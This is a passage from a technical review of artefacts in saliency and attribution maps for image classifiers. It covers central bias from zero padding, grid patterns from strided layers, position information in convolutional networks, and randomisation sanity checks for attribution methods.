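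A uniform gradient at the top is realistic. Many classifiers average each feature map over all positions before the last layer, which gives every position the same gradient. VGG-16 instead has separate weights for each position in its final layers. But the argument requires only that the expected squared gradient be the same at every position, and this holds before training because the weights have the same variance everywhere.

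In two dimensions, the path counts for a pixel's row and column positions multiply. For a 5 by 5 image and two zero-padded layers, the centre has 9 × 9 = 81 paths, the middle of each side has 45 and each corner has 25. The typical gradient in a corner is 56 per cent of the gradient at the centre. The average map is brightest at the centre and fades towards the corners, although the map from any one random network is noisy and may not show this pattern.

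The same counts describe activations in the forward pass, because a unit at the edge of a feature map adds up fewer non-zero inputs. If the image is equally strong everywhere, the expected squared activations after two layers are also in the ratio 5:8:9:8:5. This matters for Grad-CAM because it averages its gradients over all positions, so its spatial layout comes from the feature maps alone.

The derivation leaves out several parts of real networks:

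- A ReLU blocks the gradient wherever a unit is inactive. Luo and colleagues assume that activations are symmetric around zero and that the pattern of active units is independent of the weights and of the gradients above. Each ReLU then halves the expected square at every position and leaves the shape alone. (They give the factor as a quarter, but a half follows from their assumptions.) The independence assumption is only an approximation, since the weights help to decide which units are active.
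- ResNets have skip connections, which carry values past some layers unchanged. These give every pixel a direct path that loses nothing at the border, so the shortage at the edge is smaller than in a plain stack of the same layers.
- Layers with a stride of two move the filter two positions at a time. This can give neighbouring pixels different counts even in the middle of the image.

### The effective receptive field

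Luo and colleagues measured how much each input pixel influences one unit deep in the network, using the gradient of the unit's output with respect to that pixel. The unit's theoretical receptive field contains every pixel with a path to the unit, while its effective receptive field contains only the pixels with a non-negligible influence.

With filters three pixels wide, the path counts from one unit are 1, 1, 1 after one layer, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 after two and 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1 after three. Each path is like a walk that steps left, straight on or right at every layer, and most walks end near where they started. As the number of layers grows, the counts approach a Gaussian curve. For $n$ layers of width $k$, its standard deviation is

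$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

Twenty convolutional layers with kernels of width three give a theoretical receptive field 41 pixels wide, but the effective field has a standard deviation of only 3.7 pixels. The theoretical field grows in proportion to depth, while the effective field grows with the square root of depth, so the effective field covers a smaller share of the theoretical field in deeper networks. In simulations, the effective field's size grew as depth to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5.

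The figures in this paper show a bright blob in the centre because Luo and colleagues started the backward pass from the central unit of the output grid. The blob is therefore not evidence of a central bias in classifiers. A unit near a corner would have its blob near that corner. When a classifier averages all the units, their blobs overlap and add up to an even surface in the interior. The surface falls off only near the border, where fewer blobs overlap because there are no units beyond the edge.

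Receptive field growth still contributes to a central bias because it determines how far that fall-off reaches into the image. If the fields are wide enough, the dark zones from opposite sides meet, and the whole map is brightest at the center and darkens toward the edges. In a network without padding, only a few central output units may remain, and the map of the class score is then close to a single central blob.

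These predictions are for random weights, and training changes the effective receptive field. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, and found that the field grew substantially but still did not fill the image, even though its theoretical width was 74 pixels. In a network that labels every part of a street scene, the effective diameter grew from about 100 to almost 150 pixels, while the theoretical diameter was 505. The dome's size in an untrained network is therefore a poor estimate of its size after training.

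### Random networks and random images

*When Random Saliency Looks Trained* (International Conference on Machine Learning, ICML, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that network structure alone can centre an attribution map. Its abstract describes controlled ablations, which change parts of a network to see what each contributes, and traces a central bias to zero padding and the growth of receptive fields. The bias persisted when the weights were random, so training could not have produced it. It also persisted when the images were random, which rules out photographers' habit of centring their subjects as the cause.

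The bias was largely absent from vision transformers and multilayer perceptrons, as expected from path counting. In a multilayer perceptron, every pixel connects to every unit of the first layer, so all pixels have the same number of paths. In a standard vision transformer, each pixel belongs to exactly one patch and attention connects each patch to all the others, so border pixels also have as many paths as central ones.

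The paper also introduces a corner-shift benchmark and a Center-Shift Index, which measure how attribution redistributes when an object moves. Training shifted some attribution towards the object, while the architecture still dominated the maps of randomised networks. The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it does not establish how much of a trained network's map is due to the central bias.

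Adebayo and colleagues reported that maps from trained and random networks resemble each other. Multiplication by the input could explain this, but a shared central dome could also explain it, because the dome would make two maps similar even for a method that never multiplies by the input.

It also complicates an earlier result from *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, in which Cao and Wu (2021) found that a randomly initialised convolutional network could localise objects surprisingly well without any training. They concluded that convolutional networks have a built-in tendency to focus on objects, which they named Tobias. But when the object is in the centre of the photograph, a tendency to focus on the centre would produce the same result. A central pattern on random images can't be a response to objects, since those images contain none, but random networks could still respond to objects as well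 as to position. The corner-shift result suggests that position has the greater effect on their maps.

Gradient maps can also contain artefacts that come from the random initial weights rather than from padding. Woerl (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, removed these artefacts by averaging over the distribution of initial weights. Averaging cancels whatever differs between sets of initial weights. If the maps show absolute values, the dark border remains, because every zero-padded network of that design has it.

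### Padding in full-size networks

Alsallakh, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Are Convolutional Networks Inherently Foveated?*, counted paths in standard classifiers. They call the central advantage "foveation", after the region of sharp vision in the eye. For ordinary filters, without gaps between their weights, their formula for the width of the affected border zone simplifies to

$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(k_i - p_i - s_i)\prod_{j=1}^{i-1}s_j$$

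Here $k_i$ is the filter width in layer $i$, $p_i$ the number of zeros added on each side and $s_i$ the stride. A layer with width 3 and stride 1 contributes one unit with padding and two without it. The product of the strides converts these units into image pixels. After four layers with a stride of two, one unit equals 16 pixels, so the late layers contribute most of the width.

VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16, has groups of 2, 2, 4, 4 and 4 convolutional layers and halves the grid between groups. Its border zone is 2 + 2×2 + 4×4 + 4×8 + 4×16 = 118 pixels wide with zero padding and 236 without padding. For ResNet-50, Alsallakh and colleagues calculate 180 pixels with zero padding, so an image would have to be more than 360 pixels across for any pixel to have the maximum number of paths. ImageNet classifiers usually receive images 224 pixels across, so the border zone covers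 the entire image.

Most of the loss of influence in the zone is close to the edge, and the zone's width does not measure how much influence its pixels lose. Zero padding greatly reduces this loss. Without padding, a corner pixel has exactly one path to the final layer however deep the network is, while with zero padding the number of paths from that pixel grows quickly with depth but stays far below that of a central pixel. Alsallakh and colleagues describe the remaining effect as mild. The zone is equally wide in pixels at every image size, so it covers a larger share of a small image.

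The brightest point of this built-in pattern is often slightly off centre. When a filter three pixels wide moves in steps of two across a map with an even number of columns, it uses the zeros on the left but stops before reaching those on the right. The same happens at the top and bottom. Pixels on the right and at the bottom then have fewer paths, which shifts the centre of the pattern up and to the left.

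*Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) reports that an input of 224 pixels causes uneven zero padding at every layer that shrinks the grid in ResNet and MobileNet, a smaller classifier. The uneven zeros also made the filters lopsided during training. Retraining five networks on images padded to 225 pixels made the filters much more symmetrical and raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points.

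### Lines and dim borders in feature maps

Padding also changes the activations near the border, where a filter meets a sharp step between the feature map and the surrounding zeros. Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues discovered this when a traffic-light detector found a light in one video frame but missed it in the next, after the scene had moved slightly up or down.

When the detector was given a blank image made entirely of zeros, the first layer's output was constant because the padding matched the image. That layer adds a learned constant to each output, so the second layer received non-zero values surrounded by zero padding, and a border one pixel wide appeared. In later layers the border grew thicker and split into several lines, which started to spread inwards at around the eighth layer.

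The lines affected what the network could detect. A clearly visible traffic light scored only 7 per cent when it lay in a horizontal band near the top, but it scored high when the researchers moved the image up or down. Retraining with mirrored pixels instead of zeros raised average precision, a standard detection score, from 49.6 to 57 per cent. A box counted as correct if it overlapped the true one by at least half.

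These experiments measured feature maps and detection scores, but attribution methods that use activations, such as Grad-CAM, would include the same lines. In *Debugging the Internals of Convolutional Networks*, Alsallakh, Wang and colleagues recommend using constant and random images to find the lines, because photographs trigger so many other responses that the lines are hard to see. Averaging all the feature maps in a layer also makes them clearer.

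*AdaSpot* (2026) describes a video model that uses a map of activation strength to choose which region of each frame to examine closely. With zero padding, its maps for tennis videos generally followed the ball but were noticeably weaker near the borders, so the model avoided choosing regions at the edge of the frame even when the ball was there. The paper reports no such effect in any experiment with replicate padding, which repeats the outermost pixels.

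Activations can also be stronger at the border than at the centre. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) found a group of units that responded strongly to every stimulus, and traced it to padding artefacts at the edges of feature maps. The group disappeared when the analysis sampled only the central regions. Added constants and training can each strengthen border activations, but the simple path count, which predicts weaker activations there, leaves out both.

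### Alternatives to zero padding

The two main papers by Alsallakh and colleagues compare several ways to fill the border. All of them except full zero padding keep the feature map the same size.

| Padding | Paths from edge pixels | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | fewer | can produce lines in feature maps |
| Full zeros (twice as many) | equal | output grows at every layer |
| Wrap-around | equal | treats opposite edges as neighbours |
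| Mirror, edge pixel included | equal | edge pixels meet some weights repeatedly and others never |
| Mirror, edge pixel left out | fewer, with an excess just inside the edge | the bias grows over successive layers |
| Replicate | equal for one-pixel padding, more for wider padding | repeats the outermost pixels |

Equal path counts do not always produce an even gradient map. In the one-layer example with a row of five pixels, mirror padding that includes the edge pixel makes the first pixel appear twice in the padded row. The filter multiplies that pixel by one weight twice, by another once and by the third never, which makes three paths, as for any interior pixel. But the two paths through the same weight can't cancel, because they always have the same sign. With random weights and a uniform gradient at the top, the expected squared gradient is 2² + 1² = 5 times $C$ at the edge and 3 times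 $C$ in the interior, so the edge is about 29 per cent brighter.

Activations don't have this problem, because each output still combines three non-zero values through three different weights. When the padding is one pixel wide, replicate padding is the same as this kind of mirror padding, which may be why it removed the dim border in *AdaSpot*'s maps. For a gradient map, wrap-around padding is safer because each pixel is multiplied by every weight exactly once.

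Changing the padding of a trained network can remove part of the fixed pattern, but it also changes the network that the map is supposed to explain. Some learned filters depend on the zero padding. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) estimates that networks use 1 to 3 per cent of their complexity on the edges of the data.

### Grids, blocks and highlighted borders

Layers that shrink the grid produce other fixed patterns. If a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, consecutive positions overlap by one pixel, so pixels along a row alternate between one path and two. In two dimensions, the counts are 1, 2 and 4 in a repeating pattern. Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues found this checkerboard in the path counts of ResNets. VGG-19 avoids it because its pooling windows are two pixels wide and move two pixels at a time, so they never overlap. A checkerboard appeared when the team widened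 the windows to three pixels.

A one-pixel filter with a stride of two is the extreme case. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that such a layer, found in both ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, uses only a quarter of its input positions. The other positions receive no gradient through that layer.

Gradients can also form a grid when every pixel has the same number of paths to the output. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a uniform image of 16 by 16 pixels and a 2 by 2 filter with three weights of 1 and one of −1. With a stride of two, each pixel has exactly one path and is multiplied by only one of the four weights. The gradient is therefore −1 at one pixel in each 2 by 2 block and 1 at the other three, which makes a regular grid even though the image is uniform.

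Herdt and colleagues tried to remove such grids from gradient maps computed in hidden layers. One method averaged four slightly shifted copies of the gradient at each layer with a stride, without changing the network's predictions. Another replaced those layers with smoother ones trained to give the same outputs. This reduced ResNet-34's accuracy on ImageNet by only 0.17 percentage points and made the maps visibly smoother.

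But the smoother maps were not clearly more faithful. With DeepLift, an attribution method that compares the network's activations with those for a reference image, the replacement networks had insertion scores 2 per cent better than the original but deletion scores 12 per cent worse. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original network may really rely on some pixels more than others because of its stride. Their result with a third method supports this. When they averaged shifted copies in the forward pass as well, ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 73.3 to 53.3 per cent. If the network depends that much on which positions its filters sample, then part of the grid correctly describes the network, even though it looks like noise.

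Grid patterns also appear in the explanations of B-cos networks, which are designed so that each output can be written as a sum of contributions from the pixels. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) traces these patterns to layers with a stride. The explanation is calculated from the network's linear summary of the image, so any regular distortion in that summary appears directly in the map. Smoothing the map would hide the grid but leave it in the network, so the paper changes how the network shrinks its feature maps.

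Max-pooling produces less regular noise. It keeps the largest value in each window and passes the whole gradient back to that value's position, so the other positions receive none. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) identifies this as a main source of fine-grained artefacts in gradient maps and reports much less of this noise when average-pooling replaces max-pooling. The spacing of the windows is fixed, but the position of the largest value in each window depends on the image. Averaging the maps of many photographs would therefore remove much of this noise but would leave a grid caused by uneven path counts.

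Grad-CAM maps have coarser blocks. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) examined three networks that end in a grid of 7 by 7 cells, which Grad-CAM enlarges 32 times in each direction to cover a 224 by 224 pixel image. The maps showed square blocks whose edges matched those of the cells. Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights the feature maps differently, produced the same blocks because it enlarges the same grid. The photograph can still change the brightness of each block, so only the positions of the block edges are independent of content. The grid alone may make an object that crosses a block edge appear wider or displaced in the map.

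Some attribution methods also amplify unusual activations at the border. RectGrad, described in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019), multiplies each unit's activation by its gradient and uses the product to decide which units may pass the gradient back. Zero padding can make a border unit's activation unusually strong, which can shift the map toward the edge of the image and away from relevant features. The paper proposes setting the gradient to zero at the border before each padded layer. According to the paper, this may make features near the edge too faint, so the fix can replace a bright border with a dark one.

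### Patterns in transformers

Untrained vision transformers lack a central bias, but their maps can still contain structural patterns. *Does Explainability Transfer?* found blocks in the Grad-CAM maps of three networks, all of which use attention and combine small patches into larger regions from stage to stage. One of them, Swin, computes attention within small windows and shifts the windows between layers. The shifting doesn't explain the blocks, because the other two networks don't shift their windows and showed the same or stronger blocks. The common factor is the coarse final grid.

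Gradient maps for Swin have no such blocks, because they have the full resolution of the image, but they do show a finer texture that lines up with the attention windows. The paper reports this texture as a visual observation, without measuring it, and suggests that the gradient flows through the windows. If so, the texture is the transformer's equivalent of the grids that strided filters produce.

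Border effects may also occur in transformers. Kümmerer and colleagues suspected border artefacts in the networks behind their gaze model, which include the vision transformer DINOv2, but they did not test for them directly. A transformer's position codes could also become biased towards the centre during training, which tests of untrained networks would not reveal.

*DAVE* (2026) proposes a way to suppress fine-grained artefacts in attribution maps for vision transformers. The method isolates the part of the network's local linear behaviour that moves with the image, then averages this part over many slightly altered copies of the image. Averaging weakens whatever changes from one copy to the next, but on its own it would leave any pattern that all the copies share, such as a fine grid or a bright centre.

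## When a centred map is a correct report of the classifier

A spatial prior in an attribution map can come from the attribution method or from the classifier. If the method adds it, the map misrepresents the classifier. But if the classifier gives more weight to the middle of the image, a map that is bright in the middle of every photograph may be accurate.

### A linear classifier that favours the centre

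The simplest case is a linear classifier, whose score for class $c$ is a weighted sum of pixel values plus a constant:

$$s_c(x) = b_c + \sum_i w_{c,i}\,x_i$$

The gradient map is therefore the list of weights, which is the same for every image. The map is exact because brightening pixel $i$ by $\delta$ changes the score by $w_{c,i}\,\delta$, regardless of the size of $\delta$ or the values of the other pixels.

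Suppose a linear classifier scores a row of five pixels using the weights 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. Its gradient map correctly peaks in the middle for every image, because a spot of light adds three times as much to the score there as at either end. A map can therefore be faithful to the classifier even if it is the same for every image.

These weights are also the path counts of the small unpadded network in the previous section. With every weight set to one and no ReLU, that network is a linear classifier. The central peak in its map comes entirely from its architecture, yet the map shows the network's sensitivity correctly. *When Random Saliency Looks Trained* traced a central pattern to the architecture, which explains where the pattern comes from but doesn't show that the map is wrong.

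Srinivas and Fleuret distinguish two kinds of importance, and sensitivity is only one of them. If only the leftmost pixel is bright, the gradient map still peaks in the middle, even though that pixel accounts for everything the image adds to the score. Gradient times input would show that pixel's contribution.

The same central peak would be an artefact if the five weights were equal and the attribution method multiplied every map by a central blob. The maps would look identical in the two cases, so one can distinguish them only by examining the classifier's behaviour.

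In a deep network, the gradient generally varies from image to image, but at any one image it is the exact derivative. A central peak in a raw gradient map therefore reflects a real difference in sensitivity to very small changes. It may not predict how the classifier responds when something covers a whole object. If a method modifies the gradient or enlarges a coarse grid, a central peak in its map may not reflect even that difference in sensitivity.

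### How a trained network can use position

Favouring the centre can help a classifier, because photographers tend to centre their subjects, including in the images used for training. *Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025) used boxes drawn by annotators to locate the objects in ImageNet. Most were near the middle, few were in the corners, and on average they filled about half of the image.

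To use this regularity, a network needs information about position. A vision transformer gets it from position encodings. A convolutional network can get it from zero padding, even though each filter applies the same weights everywhere. A filter can learn to respond to the step between the image and the surrounding zeros, and later layers can pass that signal inwards.

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) found a surprising amount of position information in common networks in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) extended the work in *Position, Padding and Predictions*. They froze a trained network and trained one small convolutional layer to turn its features into a target that was the same for every image. One target changed steadily from left to right, and another was a central blob. The small layer had no padding, so the position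 information had to come from the features it received.

For the left-to-right target, the correlation between prediction and target was 0.74 with features from VGG-16 and 0.93 with features from ResNet-152. When the layer received only the raw photograph, the correlation was 0.01. With ResNet-152 features, the correlation was 0.99 on a completely black image, which has no content that could indicate position. Deeper layers of VGG-16 contained more position information than early ones.

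Removing the zero padding from the trained VGG-16 cut the correlation from 0.74 to 0.38. This also disturbs a network whose weights have adapted to the padding, so a better comparison trains a separate network for each kind of border. Islam and colleagues did this with a five-layer network:

| Padding during training | Left-to-right target | Central blob |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Wrap-around | 0.30 | 0.46 |
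| Replicate | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Mirror | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| None | 0.20 | 0.43 |

Zero padding gave the most position information. The paper's abstract states that a network cannot encode position without padding, which is too strong given the last row. Some of the remaining position information may come from the photographs, since objects tend to be in the middle.

Position information can survive when a classifier averages each feature map before the final layer. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) attributes this to the separate feature maps, or channels. For example, if one feature map responds only near the left border, its average still carries information about the left side of the image.

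A small experiment shows how padding alone can support a central pattern. Researchers building a model of drivers' gaze trained fully convolutional networks to draw a white square in the middle of a black output, using uniform or random-noise inputs that contained no information about the square. The networks still learned to draw a central pattern, and larger receptive fields made it more accurate. Units whose receptive fields reach the padding can learn to output black, which leaves only units near the middle to output white. For an input 128 pixels wide and a square covering 4 of the 32 output columns, an exact solution required a receptive field at least 112 pixels wide.

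The networks failed when the researchers cropped the input and target together at random places. They added the padding after the crop, so the square was no longer a fixed distance from the border. Padding had given the networks information about position, but they could use it only when the training data linked position to the answer.

These experiments show what a network can learn, but a classifier may contain position information that hardly affects its answers. To test this, *Padding Aware Neurons* looked for filters whose responses along a border row or column differed from their responses elsewhere, including their most extreme responses to ordinary edges. It found 81 in ResNet-50, about 2 per cent of the network's filters. The researchers then switched those filters from zero padding to mirror padding without retraining.

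Across the ImageNet validation images, the total probability that the network gave to "drum" fell by 9 per cent, and the total for "cheetah" rose by 10 per cent. Switching 81 other filters from the same layers had little effect on most classes. But among the 5,000 images whose outputs changed most, the predicted class changed for only 67. Padding-aware filters in this network therefore shifted the scores but rarely determined the predicted class. The test covers only filters that respond to the padding directly, so it may underestimate the effect of position information that has spread to later layers.

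### Accuracy at the centre and in the corners

A more direct approach is to put the same object in different places and see whether the classifier still recognises it. For *Corner Cases*, Fatima and colleagues cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and filled the holes with generated background. They resized each object's box to 56, 84 or 112 pixels and pasted it into the centre or top right corner of a 224-pixel image, using either the object's own background or one from another photograph.

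The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy in per cent, before and after extra training on equal numbers of images from every combination of size, position and background.

| Object size, background | Before: centre | Before: corner | After: centre | After: corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 pixels, own | 45.8 | 36.7 | 62.3 | 60.8 |
| 56 pixels, other | 11.8 | 6.8 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 84 pixels, own | 62.2 | 56.8 | 73.4 | 72.6 |
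| 84 pixels, other | 23.4 | 24.2 | 69.8 | 70.0 |
| 112 pixels, own | 72.4 | 70.2 | 77.2 | 77.1 |
| 112 pixels, other | 55.9 | 55.6 | 75.3 | 75.5 |

The classifier was clearly more accurate on small objects in the centre when they were on their own backgrounds, but position made almost no difference for large objects. Size mattered more than position. Enlarging a central object from 56 to 112 pixels on its own background raised accuracy by 27 points, while moving the small object from the corner to the centre raised it by 9. Other networks were more sensitive to position. Hiera, a vision transformer, recognised 49 per cent of the smallest objects on their own backgrounds in the centre and 34 per cent in the corner.

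The extra training almost closed the gap in ResNet-50 without changing its architecture or padding. This suggests that the network had learned its centre bias from the data, and that zero padding doesn't make such a bias inevitable. However, the extra training used the same two positions as the test, so the network may not have become equally accurate at every position. More varied training images don't necessarily close the gap either. A standard set of image alterations raised ResNet-50's overall accuracy but widened the gap for the largest objects on other backgrounds from almost nothing to 9 points.

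Moving an object can also change which evidence the classifier uses. In one of the paper's examples, a network recognised a tench (a freshwater fish) in the centre of the image but labelled it "zucchini" when it was off-centre. If the background produced that label, a faithful map for "zucchini" would highlight the background, not the fish.

*Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a preference for the centre in CLIP and related models. These models score how well an image matches a text, and can classify an image by comparing it with a written label for each class. The study tested 17 models on 418 photographs of an object on, under or beside a piece of furniture. Each model had to choose among four descriptions, and the correct one named both the object and the furniture. Objects on the furniture counted as central because they were usually near the middle of the image.

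Every model did worse on the off-centre photographs, by between 17.5 and 56 percentage points. OpenAI's larger CLIP model had the smallest drop, from 94.2 to 76.7 per cent. But the two groups differ in more than position, since an object under a table may be darker or partly hidden.

The GRID tests control for this. Chew and colleagues divided a textured canvas into 7 by 7 cells and placed the same small picture either in the central cell or in a random cell of the outer ring. The pictures came from three standard collections of everyday objects, clothing and food. With pictures one transformer patch wide, four CLIP models averaged 25.5 per cent in the centre and 22.1 per cent in the outer ring, a gap of about 3.5 points, compared with 36 points for the same models on the furniture photographs.

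Position alone therefore probably explains only part of the larger gap. GRID may understate the effect of position, though, because the models recognised few of these tiny pictures at any position and there was no other object in the centre.

The paper attributes the bias to pooling, the step that combines all the patches into one description of the image. In many of these models, an added class token collects information from the patches through attention. In the examples shown, the class token attended mostly to the middle of the image, while other parts of the final layer still attended to objects near the edge. In one photograph, "dog" was among the main concepts in the image's description when the dog was in the centre, but not when it was near the edge.

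Chew and colleagues tried to correct this by removing the attention that the class token gives to itself and sharing it among the patches in proportion to the attention they already received. On the furniture photographs, this raised the four models' off-centre accuracy by 8.9 points on average and reduced the gap from 36 to 32 points. On GRID, accuracy rose slightly in both positions, and the gap shrank only from 3.45 to 3.43 points.

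The small effect on the gap is unsurprising. The correction multiplies the attention to every patch by the same factor, so a central patch keeps its advantage over an outer one. The results support the claim that pooling loses information, but are weaker evidence that pooling causes the preference for the centre.

### What happens near the border

Szabó and Horváth (2023), in *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets*, controlled where objects appeared during training. They trained U-nets, convolutional networks that label every pixel, to find and identify handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds. They trained some networks on images with digits only in the central 30 per cent of the width and height, and others on images with digits only outside the central 70 per cent. No digit was cut off.

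When the networks trained on central digits had to find digits near the edge, their loss (the error that training tries to reduce) was more than 16,000 times higher than on central digits. The networks trained on digits near the edge had a loss only about 1.9 times higher when tested in the centre. When training digits stayed within the central 60 per cent of the image, the loss began to rise rapidly at positions more than 30 per cent of the way in from the edge.

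Szabó and Horváth also compared the gradient map for a centred digit with the maps for shifted copies of the same image. In networks trained on central digits, the maps changed sharply as the digit approached the border, and so did the networks' performance. With wrap-around padding, the large changes in the maps disappeared, along with nearly all of the extra loss. The changes in the original maps therefore reflected a real change in the network. However, these networks label pixels, so image classifiers may behave differently.

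Their result on ImageNet classifiers needs more caution. They shifted 100 photographs so that the object lay at the border, and whatever left one side of the frame reappeared on the other. ResNet-50 scored 5 per cent on these images, compared with 72.1 per cent on the ordinary test set. After training with wrap-around padding, it scored 65 per cent on the shifted images.

*Corner Cases* found that ResNet-50's accuracy dropped by only 2 to 9 points when objects kept their own backgrounds, so position alone is unlikely to explain a 67-point drop. The shifted set was small and hand-made, and shifting left a seam inside each picture. Szabó and Horváth argue that the seam was not the cause, because smaller shifts also produced one and did little harm. The recovery is also less informative than it looks. In a network with wrap-around padding, a wrapped shift moves the feature maps by the same amount,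 apart from small effects of stride, and ResNet-50 then averages over all positions, so its output barely changes. Photographs taken with the object near the edge would be a harder test.

### What to measure before calling the centre an artefact

If a classifier gives more weight to the centre, removing the central bias from its maps makes them less faithful. For example, the five-pixel classifier's gradient map is always 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, so subtracting the average map leaves zero everywhere, as though no pixel affected the score. The subtraction can still show how one photograph's map differs from the others, but the result no longer describes everything the classifier depends on.

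Before treating a centred map as an artefact, a researcher therefore needs to know how the classifier responds to the same change in different places. One suitable measure is the average change in the class score when the same patch appears at position $p$:

$$D(p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[s_c\big(x_i \text{ with the patch at } p\big) - s_c(x_i)\right]$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_N$ are backgrounds without the object. Like the textures in GRID, they should have no typical layout, or the patch will cover more important content in some places than in others. Sliding a grey square over ordinary photographs has this problem, because a square in the middle usually hides the object.

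Several of the findings above affect how to carry out the measurement:

- The score matters as well as the predicted class, as the test of padding-aware filters showed.
- The effect of position varies with the size of the object and with the class, so one patch can't stand for all of them.
- The positions should cover the whole frame. *CIVET* (2025) tested models that answer questions about images by placing an object in each cell of a 9 by 9 grid. One model, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, did worst in the top corners and was almost perfect at the bottom. A comparison between the centre and the average of the edges would have hidden this.
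- The change should match what the map claims to measure. For a gradient map that shows absolute values, that means a slight change in brightness and the average size of the response, ignoring its sign. For a map of contributions, it means adding or removing the whole patch.

The researcher can then compare $D(p)$, or the matching measure of sensitivity, with the average attribution map. If the response is equally strong everywhere but the average map has a bright centre, the attribution method is adding the pattern. If both fall off towards the edges in the same proportion, the centred map is correct. In an intermediate case, where the classifier responds twice as strongly in the centre but the map is ten times as bright there, the map correctly shows a stronger response in the centre but greatly exaggerates the difference.

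## Maps that follow edges and brightness rather than the trained model

Some attribution maps behave much like an edge detector. They change completely from one photograph to the next but hardly change when the classifier's weights or the target class do. This fault is easy to confuse with a spatial prior, but the two need different tests.

Averaging the attribution maps of many photographs reveals a spatial prior, but it hides a tendency to follow edges, because the edges lie in different places in each photograph and blur together. Moving the object doesn't reveal this tendency either, since the edges move with it. To detect it, a researcher has to keep the photograph fixed and change the network.

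### Replacing the weights or the labels

Adebayo and colleagues introduced two tests that do this. In the weight test, they computed a map for a trained network, then replaced the network's weights with random ones and recomputed the map for the same image. If the two maps look alike, the map contains little information about what the network learned. They randomised the layers in a cascade, from the layer nearest the output down, until the whole network was random. They also ran a version that randomised one layer at a time. The largest network they tested was Inception v3, a convolutional ImageNet classifier, which they randomised in 17 steps.

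The label test used a second network trained on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "coat". Training continued until the network's answers matched the shuffled labels for more than 95 per cent of the training images. It could do this only by memorising the training examples, and on new images it did no better than guessing. A map that reflects the relationship between images and labels should therefore differ between this network and one trained on the true labels.

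The gradient map and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM barely changed in the weight test, even when every layer was random. In the label test, guided backpropagation changed visibly but still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence. The maps that changed least with the weights also looked most like the output of an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Nie, Zhang and Patel, which offers the explanation that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

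With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the junco's outline was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomised part of the model, and the absolute values of the old and new maps remained rank-correlated. The correlation between signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Whether a pixel counted for or against the class therefore depended on the trained weights, but a user looking at the map's overall shape would not have noticed the difference.

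### How a random network can draw the image

Multiplication by the input is one of two reasons the image remains visible in the maps. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied the same image by two unrelated random vectors in place of gradients, and the two products looked much alike. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, Gupta and Arora (2019) use this experiment to explain the failed tests.

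A short calculation shows how large the effect can be. Let $x$ be the pixel values, and let $u$ and $v$ be independent random gradients drawn from a standard normal distribution. The signed maps $xu$ and $xv$ have an expected correlation of zero. For the absolute values, the correlation across a large image is approximately

$$\frac{\tfrac{2}{\pi}\,\mathrm{Var}(|x|)}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]-\tfrac{2}{\pi}\,(\mathbb{E}|x|)^2}$$

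If a white digit with pixel value 1 covers 20 per cent of a black image, the correlation between the maps from two networks that share nothing is 0.58, so the same pixels would appear to matter to both. If every pixel were equally bright, the correlation would be zero, because the image would add no shared pattern to the maps.

The other mechanism doesn't require multiplying by the input. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active units. In an evenly lit region, all the units are in the same state, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge, some units switch off and the gradient changes.

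For example, a row of pixels might have the values 1, 1, 1, 1, 4, 4, 4, 4 and a filter might have the weights 2, −2 and 1. Away from the ends of the row, every unit is active except the one centred on the first bright pixel, where the filter gives 2 × 1 − 2 × 4 + 1 × 4 = −2. The three pixels that feed this inactive unit have gradients of −1, 3 and 0, while every other pixel away from the ends has a gradient of 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. The map therefore marks the step in brightness even with an untrained filter. Another filter would give different numbers, but any departure from the constant value would still occur beside the step. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that a similar principle may apply to deeper networks, but their analysis covers only the single layer.

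### Noise, layer order and the choice of similarity measure

The weight test needs a measure of how much two maps differ, and a poor measure can reward a poor map. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps $A$ and $B$ patch by patch:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=L\times\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)+k}{\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)+k}$$

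Here $L$ is a factor that compares the average values of the two patches, and $k$ is a constant. Identical maps score 1, and a lower score counts as better on the weight test. If a method produced new random noise each time, the covariance would be near zero, and so would the score if the variances were large compared with $k$. The method would appear highly sensitive to the network's weights without using them. Binder and colleagues argue that this effect favors gradient maps, which are noisy in deep ReLU networks.

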